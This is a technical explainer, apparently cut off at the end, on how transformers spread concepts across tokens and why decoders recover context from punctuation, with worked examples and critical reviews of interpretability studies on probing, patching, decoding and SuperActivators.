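# How transformers spread a concept across tokens, and why information collects at punctuation and other low-content positions

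## How a transformer stores information at each token

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a row of vectors, one for each token, which is usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such a network computes from its internal numbers, and they often want to know which vectors hold a particular piece of information. A model may store information at the word that expresses it, such as negative feeling at "hates", but researchers have also found a good deal of it at commas, full stops, line breaks and other tokens that mean little by themselves.

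*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) uses a template that can be filled in as "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible". Suppose the text then says that John has been invited to a gala, and the model has to predict how he feels about it. To predict correctly, the model needs something like "John dislikes parties". Either it has already stored that fact at one or more earlier tokens, or it combines the separate words when it makes the prediction. If it has stored the fact, it could have done so at "hates", "parties", the comma, some later token, or several of these.

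### One vector per token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. If each word is common enough to be a single token, the sentence has ten tokens ("John", "hates", "parties", the comma, and so on), including the full stop. A token's place in the sequence is its position. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a learned table, so every comma gets the same starting vector whatever the text is about.

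The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. Leaving aside normalisation and positional encoding, as *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) does, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

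$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where each $o_i^{\ell}$ is the output of one attention head and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the feed-forward network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They prefer the name to the older "embedding" partly because they believe that the stream at a token often reserves room for information about other tokens. The vector at the comma starts out describing a comma, but nothing obliges it to go on doing only that. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

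Since the feed-forward network works on one position at a time, only attention can move information between positions. If the comma's vector contains anything about John, either an attention head moved it there or a feed-forward network computed it from what a head had moved there.

### Queries, keys and values

A layer runs several attention heads side by side. Each head multiplies the incoming vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives the position a query, a key and a value:

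$$q_i = h_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = h_j W_K, \qquad v_j = h_j W_V$$

The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets how much $i$ takes from $j$, and the value is what it takes. The head scores each match with a dot product, divides by the square root of $d$ (the number of entries in a query or key), and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

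The weights are positive and add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and maps it back to the full width of the residual stream:

$$o_i = \Big( \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j \Big) W_O$$

In an invented example, one head at the comma computes scores of 1 for "John", 2 for "hates", 1 for "parties" and 0 for the comma itself. The exponentials of these scores are about 2.7, 7.4, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives weights of roughly 0.20, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07, so more than half of what this head adds at the comma comes from "hates".

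Each attention head copies only part of the information at a position. In the original transformer, each residual vector had 512 entries and each of the eight heads carried only 64, so one head might copy the negative feeling while another copies the name. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's choice of positions is separable from what it moves. The query and key matrices determine which positions it attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what information it copies from them.

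The information available at the comma also depends on the layer. In the first layer, attention at the comma can draw only on the starting vectors, and the one at "hates" contains nothing about John. By the second layer, the vector at "hates" may already include something about John, so attention at the comma can pick up the pair in one step. A few layers later, the vector at the comma can represent a combination that no single word in the clause expresses.

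### The causal mask

Both sums above include only positions $j \le i$, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this in the part of their model that generates text by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weights on those positions exactly zero. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same device, the causal mask, in the Llama family of open models. The mask is there because, during training, the network predicts the next token at every position in parallel. Without it, the position at "hates" could draw on "parties", the token it is supposed to predict.

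Other transformers have no such mask. Devlin, Chang and colleagues' *BERT* (2018) lets every position attend in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words. Its input always begins with a special classification token, and after fine-tuning for a task, the final vector at that token represents the whole sequence. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, does the same for images. It cuts an image into square patches, treats the patches as tokens, and puts a learned classification vector in front, whose final state represents the image. In both models, the first token can represent the whole input only because it can attend to the tokens after it.

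In a causal model, no token's vector can hold information from later text. The vector at "John" is the same at every layer whether the sentence continues "hates parties" or "loves parties". Similarly, in "John hates parties, or so he tells people", the words after the comma cast doubt on the claim but can't change the vector at the comma.

The mask also determines where the whole clause first becomes available. At "hates", the model has access to John and the hating but not to what he hates. At "parties", it has all three words, though the clause could still continue ("parties that start after ten"). The comma is the first position after the clause and the first sign that the clause is probably over. The comma and every position after it can hold "John dislikes parties", but the architecture doesn't force the model to store the fact at the comma. The model computes its next-token prediction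 from the final vector at the last position. That position can get the information directly from "hates" and "parties", or from the comma if an earlier layer has gathered it there. The output may well be the same either way, so researchers have to examine the vectors or alter them to find out which happens.

### Concept directions

One way to look is to measure each vector along a line. A concept direction is a direction in the space of activations (the model's internal numbers) such that a vector's projection onto it tracks how strongly some concept is present. The concept activation at a position is the dot product of the residual vector $h$ with the direction $u$, which here has length one:

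$$c = h \cdot u$$

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough for an example. Let the sentiment direction be $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, with positive numbers for positive feeling, and let a model at some layer have these vectors:

| Token | Vector $h$ | Length | Concept activation $h \cdot u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hates" | (−2, −1, 3) | 3.7 | −2.0 |
| comma | (−1, −0.5, 4) | 4.2 | −1.0 |
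| "and" | (0.4, −0.3, 5) | 5.0 | 0.0 |

By this measure, the vector at the comma has negative sentiment, half as strong as at "hates". The vector at "and" is the longest of the three but has zero sentiment, because it has no component along the sentiment direction.

The simplest way to find $u$ is to subtract the average vector for negative examples from the average vector for positive examples. Tigges and colleagues also fit directions with classifiers and clustering, and they call the resulting projection the "sentiment activation". These methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode features as directions or low-dimensional subspaces. If a model encodes a concept in a more complex way, the dot product can miss it. A sentiment direction also measures only sentiment, so a reading of −1.0 at the comma is consistent with the comma holding "John dislikes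 parties" or only "something negative so far".

### Probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To build one for the comma, they would collect comma vectors from many sentences, label each by whether the clause before it is positive or negative, train the classifier on some, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the probe is linear, its weights also define a concept direction. High accuracy means that the vectors contain information that a classifier trained with labels can extract. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) caution in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the probe may have learned the task itself instead of revealing what the model encodes, which is why some researchers run controls with randomised labels. They add that even a very accurate probe is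 no evidence that the model uses the information for its own predictions.

Activation patching tests for use by changing the activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input; causal tracing and interchange intervention are other names for it. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third run it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with the activation at one layer and position taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference. For John, one would save the comma's vector from "John loves parties," and insert it into the run with "hates".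 The patch can also be narrower and swap only the part along a concept direction, with $\tilde h$ as the saved vector:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u + (\tilde h \cdot u)\,u$$

If the comma in the "loves" run has a concept activation of +1.0, patching changes the vector in the table from (−1, −0.5, 4) to (0.2, 1.1, 4), and only along the sentiment direction. The output may stay the same even though the comma holds the relevant information, because "hates", which the patch leaves alone, may also supply it. *PatchLens* therefore goes slightly too far in taking an unchanged output to mean that the information was elsewhere. Ferrando and colleagues also describe cases where later components compensate for an intervention.

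Ablation removes an activation instead of swapping in an informative one. Zero ablation sets the vector to zero, mean ablation replaces it with an average over many inputs, and directional ablation removes only the part along $u$, which changes the comma in the example to (−0.4, 0.3, 4), with a concept activation of zero. If performance drops, the model was relying on what was removed. Zero ablation is the crudest method because a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so the model can fail for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Mean ablation is less disruptive but still removes everything particular to that comma, including its grammar. The choice of layer also matters, because after an ablation at a single layer, later attention heads can copy the same information from "hates" to the comma again.

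### Four facts about a position

These tools give different information about the model, as do attention weights and the size of activations, which researchers also often measure. It is easy to confuse them, for example by concluding that the model stores a clause at a comma because it attends heavily to that comma.

| Fact about a position | What establishes it |
|---|---|
| What one can decode there | A probe or a concept direction, applied to its vector |
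| What the model uses there | A change in the output after patching or ablation |
| How much attention it receives | The weights $a_{ij}$ that later positions give it |
| How large its activations are | The length of its vector, or its largest entries |

These measures can differ sharply at the first token. Suppose that in some head the later positions give "John" 80 per cent of their attention, and that a few entries in its vector are a thousand times the usual size. Judged by attention and vector size, "John" would look like the most important position in the sentence. But its vector contains nothing about hating or parties, because the causal mask blocks information from later words. Such tokens exist. Sun and colleagues study attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning, and massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries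 at a few tokens. The two often occur at the same token.

A token with a low attention weight can still contribute more than one with a high weight. Ferrando and colleagues note that the weights alone don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. If the comma has a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 20, it adds a vector of length 1 to the weighted sum. "John", with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.5, adds a vector of length 0.4.

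Being able to decode a fact at a token also doesn't establish whether the model uses it from there. A probe might decode John's dislike from the comma with near-perfect accuracy even though every later head gets it from "hates", so overwriting the representation at the comma would not change the prediction. Conversely, a linear probe might find nothing at the comma because the model encodes the fact there non-linearly, even though overwriting that representation would change the prediction.

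## Recovering a sentence from its full stop

A sentiment probe can show that the comma after "John hates parties" holds something negative, but not whether it also holds "John" or "parties". To find out how much of a text a single vector contains, researchers train a second network, called a decoder, to write out the preceding words from one token's vector. This is much harder than answering a probe's yes-or-no question, yet decoders do surprisingly well at punctuation. The results are harder to interpret than they look, partly because a full stop is also the last token of its sentence and partly because the decoder fills in much of the text itself.

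### Scoring tokens by the text they give back

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, built their decoder from the model under study. They run a text through the model and collect one token's vectors from every layer. A trained pooling layer combines these into one vector, and a small two-layer network transforms the result. This becomes the input to a copy of the original model, which they train to reproduce the prefix, meaning all the text before the chosen token. The score for token $i$ is

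$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the combined vector and $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the tokens of the prefix. A low score means that the decoder gives the true prefix a high probability. If it gave "John hates parties" a probability of 0.5 from the comma's vector, the score would be 0.69; with a probability of 0.01 it would be 4.6.

They scored tokens in random passages from Wikipedia, using several sizes of model from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. In every model, determiners (words like "the" and "a") and punctuation had the lowest (best) average scores. Prepositions also did well, while nouns and adjectives did worst. This is somewhat surprising, since the vector at a noun like "parties" at least reveals that the text mentions parties, and a comma gives the decoder no such clue. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models may use these minor tokens to gather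 context.

The ranking has other possible explanations, though. As written, the formula adds up the loss over the whole prefix, so a token near the start of a passage has less to recover and should get a lower score. The paper describes no control for this. The decoder was also trained mostly on simple stories and textbook-style material, then tested on Wikipedia. It will have seen many vectors at commas and "the" during training, but far fewer at the rarer nouns in an encyclopaedia. Some of the difference between nouns and punctuation could therefore come from the decoder's training data.

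The same tokens also tended to change in a more linear way from layer to layer. To measure this, Razzhigaev and colleagues find the one matrix $A$ that best maps all the token vectors at one layer to those at the next, and take each token's remaining error:

$$E_i^{\ell} = \lVert A h_i^{\ell} - h_i^{\ell+1} \rVert$$

They call the correlation between this measure and the context score strong, but across their 13 models it ranges from 0.561 in Gemma-2-9B down to 0.050 in Llama-3 8B. These correlations account for about 31 per cent and 0.25 per cent of the variance, respectively. Fitting a single matrix to all tokens also gives the most weight to common ones, so commas and articles may have small errors simply because they are frequent.

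### Deleting stopwords and commas

If models keep context at minor tokens, deleting those tokens might hurt performance. Razzhigaev and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and BABILong-4k, which scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. They removed punctuation, stopwords (common function words such as "the" and "and"), or both. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

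| Model | MMLU, full text | MMLU, no punctuation | MMLU, no stopwords | BABILong, full text | BABILong, no punctuation | BABILong, no stopwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 42.0 | 37.7 | 33.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 38.8 | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 32.6 |

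Losing the punctuation costs about one point on MMLU and three to five on BABILong. Losing the stopwords usually costs more.

Deletion also changes the text that the model reads. Without its stopwords, "The key is in the box on the table" becomes something like "key box table", and the key's location is lost. Even when the meaning survives, the clipped style is rare in training data. To limit the loss of meaning, Razzhigaev and colleagues had GPT-4o remove only the stopwords and punctuation that it judged safe to lose. Accuracy still fell in all four models on both tests. But on BABILong, Mistral and Qwen did slightly worse after this selective pruning (31.2 and 30.8 per cent) than after losing every stopword and punctuation mark (31.4 and 32.2 per cent). These differences are small and may be noise, but if the damage came from removing places where the model stores context, removing more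 of them should have done more damage. A cleaner test would leave a comma in the text and change only its activation.

### Exact recovery from a full stop

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, set a stricter standard, under which a decoder must reproduce the whole text without a single wrong word. They tested seven open models: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B. In each, they took the vector at the final full stop at five depths (the first layer, roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and the last layer). They trained a separate six-layer transformer as the decoder for each model, depth and type of text. Each decoder receives the vector from only one layer, unlike the decoder in *LLM-Microscope*.

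| Text before the full stop | Example | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb-object sentence | The spy helped the poet. | 100% in every model at every depth |
| List of three to five nouns | lion, trouble, kindness, pepper, rubber. | Typically above 85% |
| Complex sentence | The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer. | Typically above 50% |

To get these right, the decoder has to recover the order as well as the words, since "The captain helped the baker" and "The baker helped the captain" contain the same words. The narrow range of texts makes this much easier. The simple sentences use 80 nouns and 16 verbs in a fixed frame, which gives 80 × 16 × 80 = 102,400 possible sentences, and the decoder trains on four fifths of them. Once it has learned the frame, it needs only about 17 bits to pick out the right sentence. A list of five different nouns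 from a vocabulary of 300 takes about 41 bits. Neither is much to store in a vector with between 1,600 and 5,376 entries. The results show that a full stop's vector can distinguish every sentence in a large but very regular set, but not that a decoder could recover an arbitrary sentence of ordinary prose in the same way.

The decoder already recovers the simple sentences perfectly at the first layer. What it recovers there is more like a record of which words occurred where. It can't be a summary built up over many layers, because attention at that depth has only the starting vectors to draw on.

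### How one vector can keep words in order

If the model simply added up one vector per word, the result would be the same for "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". McCoy and colleagues propose that full stops avoid this with something close to a tensor product representation, an idea that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987. Each word (a "filler") has a vector $f_i$, each place in the sentence (a "role") has a vector $r_i$, and the formula multiplies each word by its place before adding:

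$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of one vector multiplies every entry of the other, which gives a grid of numbers. In an invented example, let "John" be (1, 2), "hates" be (3, 0) and "parties" be (0, 1), and let subject, verb and object be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With such simple roles, each word ends up in its own column. "John hates parties" gives the grid on the left, and swapping the subject and object gives the one on the right:

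$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Plain addition would have given (4, 3) in both cases. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ then turn the grid into a vector as wide as the model's own. In the real fits, the role vectors have 100 entries and needn't be as simple as these, so each word's contribution can spread over the whole vector and no single entry stands for "John".

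To test the idea, they fit all the parts of the formula so that its output is as close as possible to the real full-stop vectors. They then give this output to the decoder they had already trained on the real vectors. For the simple sentences, the decoder still writes the right sentence every time.

The choice of roles matters more for complex sentences. In one version, a word's role is its position counted from both ends, so "hates" in "John hates parties" is second from the left and second from the right. In another, the role is grammatical, such as main verb or subject of the main verb. Linear positions do substantially better. This might have been an artefact of training the decoder to output words in their original order, so McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to write out the sentence's grammatical structure instead, in two different notations. Linear positions still did better.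 They conclude that full stops mainly preserve word order and that the decoder may be working out the grammar itself. Syntax may be easier to find elsewhere, since grammatical roles did better than linear ones in a later experiment across all the varying tokens in GPT-OSS.

The decoder gets 71 per cent of complex sentences right with vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96 per cent with the formula's imitations of those vectors. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the full stop has the formula's structure in a noisy form, which is plausible. But the formula receives the correct words and their positions as input, so its vectors contain the sentence by construction. Only the 71 per cent figure measures how much one can recover from the model's own full stop.

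### Full stop or last position?

McCoy and colleagues chose the full stop partly because it is the first position where a causal model has access to the whole sentence. That is a good reason to look there, but it leaves two possible explanations for the recovery rates above. The model may gather information about a sentence at full stops in particular, or any token in that position might hold just as much. All the rates come from full stops, so we can't use them to distinguish between these explanations.

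The obvious tokens to compare with the full stop are the ones on either side of it, which also have access to the whole clause. For "John hates parties.", these are "parties" and the first word of the next sentence. If the same kind of decoder recovered the sentence equally well from "parties", the full stop would not be special.

In their fine-tuning paper *Monkey Jump MoE-Style PEFT for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, Prottasha, Kowsher and colleagues (2026) claim as a theorem that each position in a causal transformer carries at least as much information about the input as the one before it. Their proof sketch shows only that the upper limit on this information rises, because each position can draw on one more token. The model could still keep less at a later position. Two different prefixes will also usually produce at least slightly different vectors at almost any later token, so an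 ideal decoder with unlimited precision could tell them apart nearly anywhere. The theorem doesn't address the more useful question of how easily a decoder of a given size can do so.

*LLM-Microscope* compares types of token and finds that nouns score lower than punctuation. But it averages scores over whole passages, and many nouns come in the middle of a clause while a full stop comes at the end, so the averages don't separate the effect of a token's type from that of its position. The result for determiners is more informative, because "the" hardly ever ends a clause yet scores about as well as punctuation. Coming last therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tokens with little meaning of their own may have more room for context. This evidence is only suggestive, however, because the problems with prefix length and the decoder's training apply to "the" as well.

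McCoy and colleagues provide better evidence that full stops aren't the only tokens to hold earlier words. They had GPT-OSS do six kinds of task, including arithmetic, simple Python code and turning active sentences into passive ones. At every layer, they replaced the vector of each input token that varied between examples with one from their formula, then let GPT-OSS produce the answer. GPT-OSS did worse when the formula included only a token's own word and position than when it also included all the preceding tokens. With the preceding tokens included, accuracy came within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. So at least some ordinary tokens must carry information about earlier ones. Each vector needn't contain every earlier word, though, because the formula can include more than the model needs and still succeed.

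*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) compares neighbouring positions around line breaks more directly, though it was designed to recover the next paragraph rather than the previous one. It extends Pochinkov's 2024 work on extracting paragraphs from token activations, using the vectors at the blank line between two paragraphs. The simplest method gives the model a prompt containing only a line break, replaces the activations there with the saved ones, and lets the model write. Another method trains a linear map from the saved activations to a text embedding, which a separate decoder turns into words. In Llama-3.2-3B, the simplest method produces text with a similarity of 0.43 to the real next paragraph, and the linear map reaches 0.55. The model scores 0.50 when given the paragraph's first five tokens and 0.20 when given nothing.

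They then applied the simple method token by token in Gemma-2-9B, to a text that moves from blockchain to ancient Mayan architecture:

| Position | Similarity to the blockchain paragraph | Similarity to the architecture paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ten tokens before the line break | 0.45–0.55 | 0.05–0.15 |
| The line break | 0.20–0.30 | 0.50–0.60 |
| Up to ten tokens after it | 0.10–0.20 | 0.70–0.80 |

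On this measure, the earlier paragraph is easier to recover just before the line break than at it. The tokens before the break include the paragraph's last words as well as its full stop, and the narrow range gives no sign that the full stop stands out. But similarity of topic is a much looser standard than word-for-word recovery. The method also relies on text the model generates, so it mainly detects what the model would write next. The line break could hold a lot of information about blockchain that never appears because the continuation doesn't need to return to the subject.

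Researchers could test this by training identical decoders on the same sentences at the final word, the full stop and the next word. They could also keep the position fixed and change the token, for instance by following "John hates parties" with "and" instead of a full stop, or put commas where no clause has ended, as in "John, however, hates parties". If decoding still worked better at the full stop than at its neighbours, the full stop would be special for some reason other than its place in the sentence.

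### What a strong decoder can find

Even if full stops did better in that comparison, the model might not use the information the decoder finds there. Later layers read a vector through particular attention heads and feed-forward networks, which may respond to only some of its contents, whereas a decoder trained to recover the sentence can use any trace that helps. McCoy and colleagues rescale every entry of a vector to have the same average and spread before decoding, which makes small but informative variations easier for the decoder to learn from. They point out that this step is linear, so the decoder could have learned it. This is a fair defence of the claim that the information is present, but it doesn't show whether the model responds to variations that small.

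A decoder can also fill in what the vector lacks. The one in *LLM-Microscope* starts as a complete language model, so it has already learned which words tend to go together. From a vector that contained only "John", "parties" and something negative, it might well produce "John hates parties". Pochinkov and colleagues warn similarly that, in their own work on future text, a complex enough probe could infer a plan from correlations even if the model has none. Giving the decoder an uninformative vector, as their empty-prompt baseline does, helps estimate how much the decoder supplies, but it doesn't rule out guessing from partial clues.

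McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that their full-stop experiments don't show that the language models use the structure found there, because editing a full-stop vector to replace one noun with another was only shown to change the output of the trained decoder. Their GPT-OSS experiments come closer to testing use. When they replaced "spy" with "astronaut" in the vector at that word and in all the later vectors that should contain a trace of it, GPT-OSS usually answered as if the sentence had been about an astronaut. Editing only the vector at the word's own position worked almost as well, so GPT-OSS seems to rely mostly on that position for the word's identity. Such single-position edits worked much less well for moving a word to a different place in the sentence, such as shifting an adjective from the object to the subject, so information about structure seems to be spread over more tokens.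 Most of these tasks involve copying or rearranging parts of the input, which may favour going back to the original word. A question about how John feels might depend more on what the model has gathered at later positions.

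## How unevenly a concept is spread over a text

The decoders in the previous section recover as many words as they can from one vector. Researchers can also measure a single concept in every vector of a text. For "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", this would show whether the negative feeling is represented almost entirely at "hates" or also substantially at the comma and the words after it.

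### Activation profiles and entropy

Let $c_i$ be the concept activation at position $i$. The list $(c_1, \dots, c_n)$ for a text of $n$ tokens is the concept's profile. To measure how evenly the concept is spread, set any negative activations to zero, divide the rest by their total, and take the entropy of the resulting shares:

$$p_i = \frac{\max(c_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(c_j, 0)}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

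The entropy is zero bits if one token has all of the concept, and $\log_2 n$ bits if all $n$ tokens have equal shares. Four equal shares give 2 bits, while shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give about 0.85 bits. The effective number of tokens is $2^H$, which is 4 for the equal shares and about 1.8 for the unequal ones. In the invented vectors from the first section, "hates", the comma and "and" had sentiment activations of −2, −1 and 0. If we reverse the direction so that positive numbers mean negative feeling, the shares are two thirds, one third and zero, and the entropy is 0.92 bits.

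Entropy doesn't depend on which token has which share, so it is the same whether the share of 0.85 belongs to "hates" or to the comma. It also doesn't depend on overall strength, because halving every activation leaves the shares unchanged. It does depend on where zero lies, which is partly the researcher's choice, since many methods subtract an average vector before measuring. For example, adding 1 to each of the three activations above gives 3, 2 and 1. The differences between the tokens stay the same, but the entropy rises from 0.92 to 1.46 bits.

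### Labelled tokens against the background

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, get round the problem of the zero point by comparing tokens with a background. In a study that first appeared in December 2025 and that they have since revised, they use texts and images with labels for where a concept occurs, and count how many of the labelled tokens stand out from tokens in samples without the concept. The vectors come from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct (text and images), Qwen3-Embedding-4B (text) and CLIP ViT-L/14 (images). There are four text datasets:

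| Dataset | Samples | What the labels mark |
|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 8,868 school essays | Passages that make a counterclaim or a rebuttal |
| El Capitan | 2,232 reviews of a Mac operating system | Sentences on one of nine topics, such as speed or installation |
| GoEmotions | 5,427 Reddit comments | An emotional comment inside neutral text added by GPT-4o |
| iSarcasm | 1,734 posts | A sarcastic tweet inside literal text added by GPT-4o |

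In the image datasets, the tokens are patches and the labels outline objects or materials.

A label on a span of text covers every token in it. One comment labeled "gratitude" reads "I didn't know that, thank you for teaching me something today!" The "I", the comma and the exclamation mark count as gratitude tokens, just as "thank" does.

Goldberg and colleagues set the threshold at the 98th percentile of background activations, so 2 per cent of background tokens exceed it. On OpenSurfaces, an image dataset with labels for materials such as wood and fabric, the proportion of in-concept tokens above the threshold grows through the early layers and levels off in the middle ones. It peaks at an average of about 40 per cent, so most patches that show wood have activations within the normal range for patches that don't. The proportions for text are generally even lower.

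When a concept is rare, even a difference as large as 40 per cent against 2 per cent isn't enough to pick out the right tokens. Suppose that 100 tokens in 10,000 belong to the concept. About 40 of these would exceed the threshold, along with 198 of the other 9,900, so only about one in six tokens above the threshold would belong to the concept. In text, part of the overlap also comes from the labels. A low gratitude activation at "I" may be accurate, since the word expresses no gratitude. This explanation is weaker for images, where every patch inside the outline does show the material.

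Goldberg and colleagues take background tokens only from samples without the concept. They exclude unlabelled tokens in a text that has the concept elsewhere, because attention may have carried the concept to those tokens. This keeps the background clean, but the comparison then omits the tokens just after a labelled span, where a summary would be likely to appear.

### Detecting a concept from its strongest token

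If a few tokens stand out clearly, they may be enough to tell whether a text contains the concept. Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens SuperActivators, and their detector reports the concept when the strongest token exceeds a strict threshold. They compare this with other ways of getting one score from many tokens, choosing the best layer and threshold for each concept and method on separate validation data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect detector. All are for Llama, with concept directions taken from linear classifiers.

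| Dataset | Last token | Mean of token scores | Averaged vector | Strongest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| iSarcasm | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Asking Llama whether the concept is present does worse than reading the strongest token on all four, scoring 0.25 on GoEmotions. Excluding iSarcasm and one synthetic image dataset, the strongest token has the best average score in 47 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and type of concept direction.

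The low scores for the last token are harder to interpret. The detector uses a direction that Goldberg and colleagues fitted to individual tokens in the labelled spans, and they set up GoEmotions so that about three quarters of the comments would end in neutral text. If Llama represents "this comment was grateful" along a somewhat different direction by that point, the detector will miss it. The choice of direction also matters in another comparison. For a fixed direction, averaging the vectors and then taking the dot product gives the same number as averaging the separate scores, so the two middle columns can differ only because the "averaged vector" method has its own direction, fitted to averages, and its own layer. On GoEmotions this makes a difference of 0.07. The 0.21 therefore shows that one particular direction works badly at the last token, and a probe trained at that position might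 do much better.

On iSarcasm, the last token does almost as well as the strongest one, and the strongest token ranks first in only one of the eight combinations of model and direction. Goldberg and colleagues suspect artefacts in the synthetic data but haven't established the cause. The sarcastic and sincere posts may have come from different GPT-4o prompts, in which case a detector could succeed by recognising the style of each prompt.

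They also varied the threshold to see how weak an activation can be and still provide useful evidence. For most concepts, detection is best when only the top 5 to 10 per cent of in-concept tokens exceed the threshold, and it gets worse as the threshold falls. They conclude that detection must be restricted to this upper tail and that the weaker activations add noise. That is true of their detector, but any detector that a single token can trigger needs a strict threshold in a long text. If 1 per cent of background tokens exceeded the threshold independently, a 300-token essay without the concept would have a 95 per cent chance of triggering the detector. The weaker activations could be informative in combination even though no single one is reliable.

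Their results on locating concepts suggest this is so, at least for images. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input token contributes to a chosen score. Goldberg and colleagues apply them to two scores, one based on the general concept direction and one based on the average of the sample's own SuperActivators. The SuperActivator score usually produces attributions that match the human labels at least as well. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, it raises Llama's F1 score from 0.49 to 0.50 with LIME and from 0.49 to 0.55 with SHAP. But the concept activations alone, with no attribution method, score 0.65. The strongest patch may be enough to detect a dog in a photograph, but the weaker patches are also needed to find its outline.

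### How attention could widen the gaps

Goldberg and colleagues explain the upper tail with a simplified attention head that responds to nothing but the concept. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $\gamma c_i c_j$, so tokens with strong activations of the same sign attend to each other most. What the head copies from position $j$ is $\lambda c_j$ along the concept direction. Putting these into the attention equations from the first section and adding the result to the residual stream gives the new activation:

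$$c_i' = c_i + \lambda \sum_j a_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\gamma c_i c_j)}{\sum_m \exp(\gamma c_i c_m)}$$

Suppose four tokens have activations 0, 0, 1 and 2, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. For each token at 0, every score is zero, so it attends equally to all four tokens. Their average activation is 0.75, and the token's activation rises by half of that, to 0.375. For the token at 1, the scores are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which give weights of about 0.21, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.32 and a weighted average of 0.892. Its activation rises by half of that, to 1.446. By the same calculation, the activation of the token at 2 rises to 2.520. The next table compares this head with one that has a much stronger preference for the concept.

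| | Activations | Lower gap (0 to 1) | Upper gap (1 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 0.375, 0.375, 1.446, 2.520 | 1.071 | 1.074 |
| After, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.375, 0.375, 1.723, 2.911 | 1.348 | 1.188 |

Both gaps grow in both cases. With the weaker head, the upper gap grows very slightly more than the lower one, while with the stronger head, the lower gap grows more.

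The general result comes from treating the new activation as a function $T$ of the old one and differentiating it. The derivative of a softmax-weighted average is a variance, so

$$T'(c) = 1 + \lambda\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}_a, \qquad T''(c) = \lambda\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[(c_j - \mathbb{E}_a[c_j])^3\big]$$

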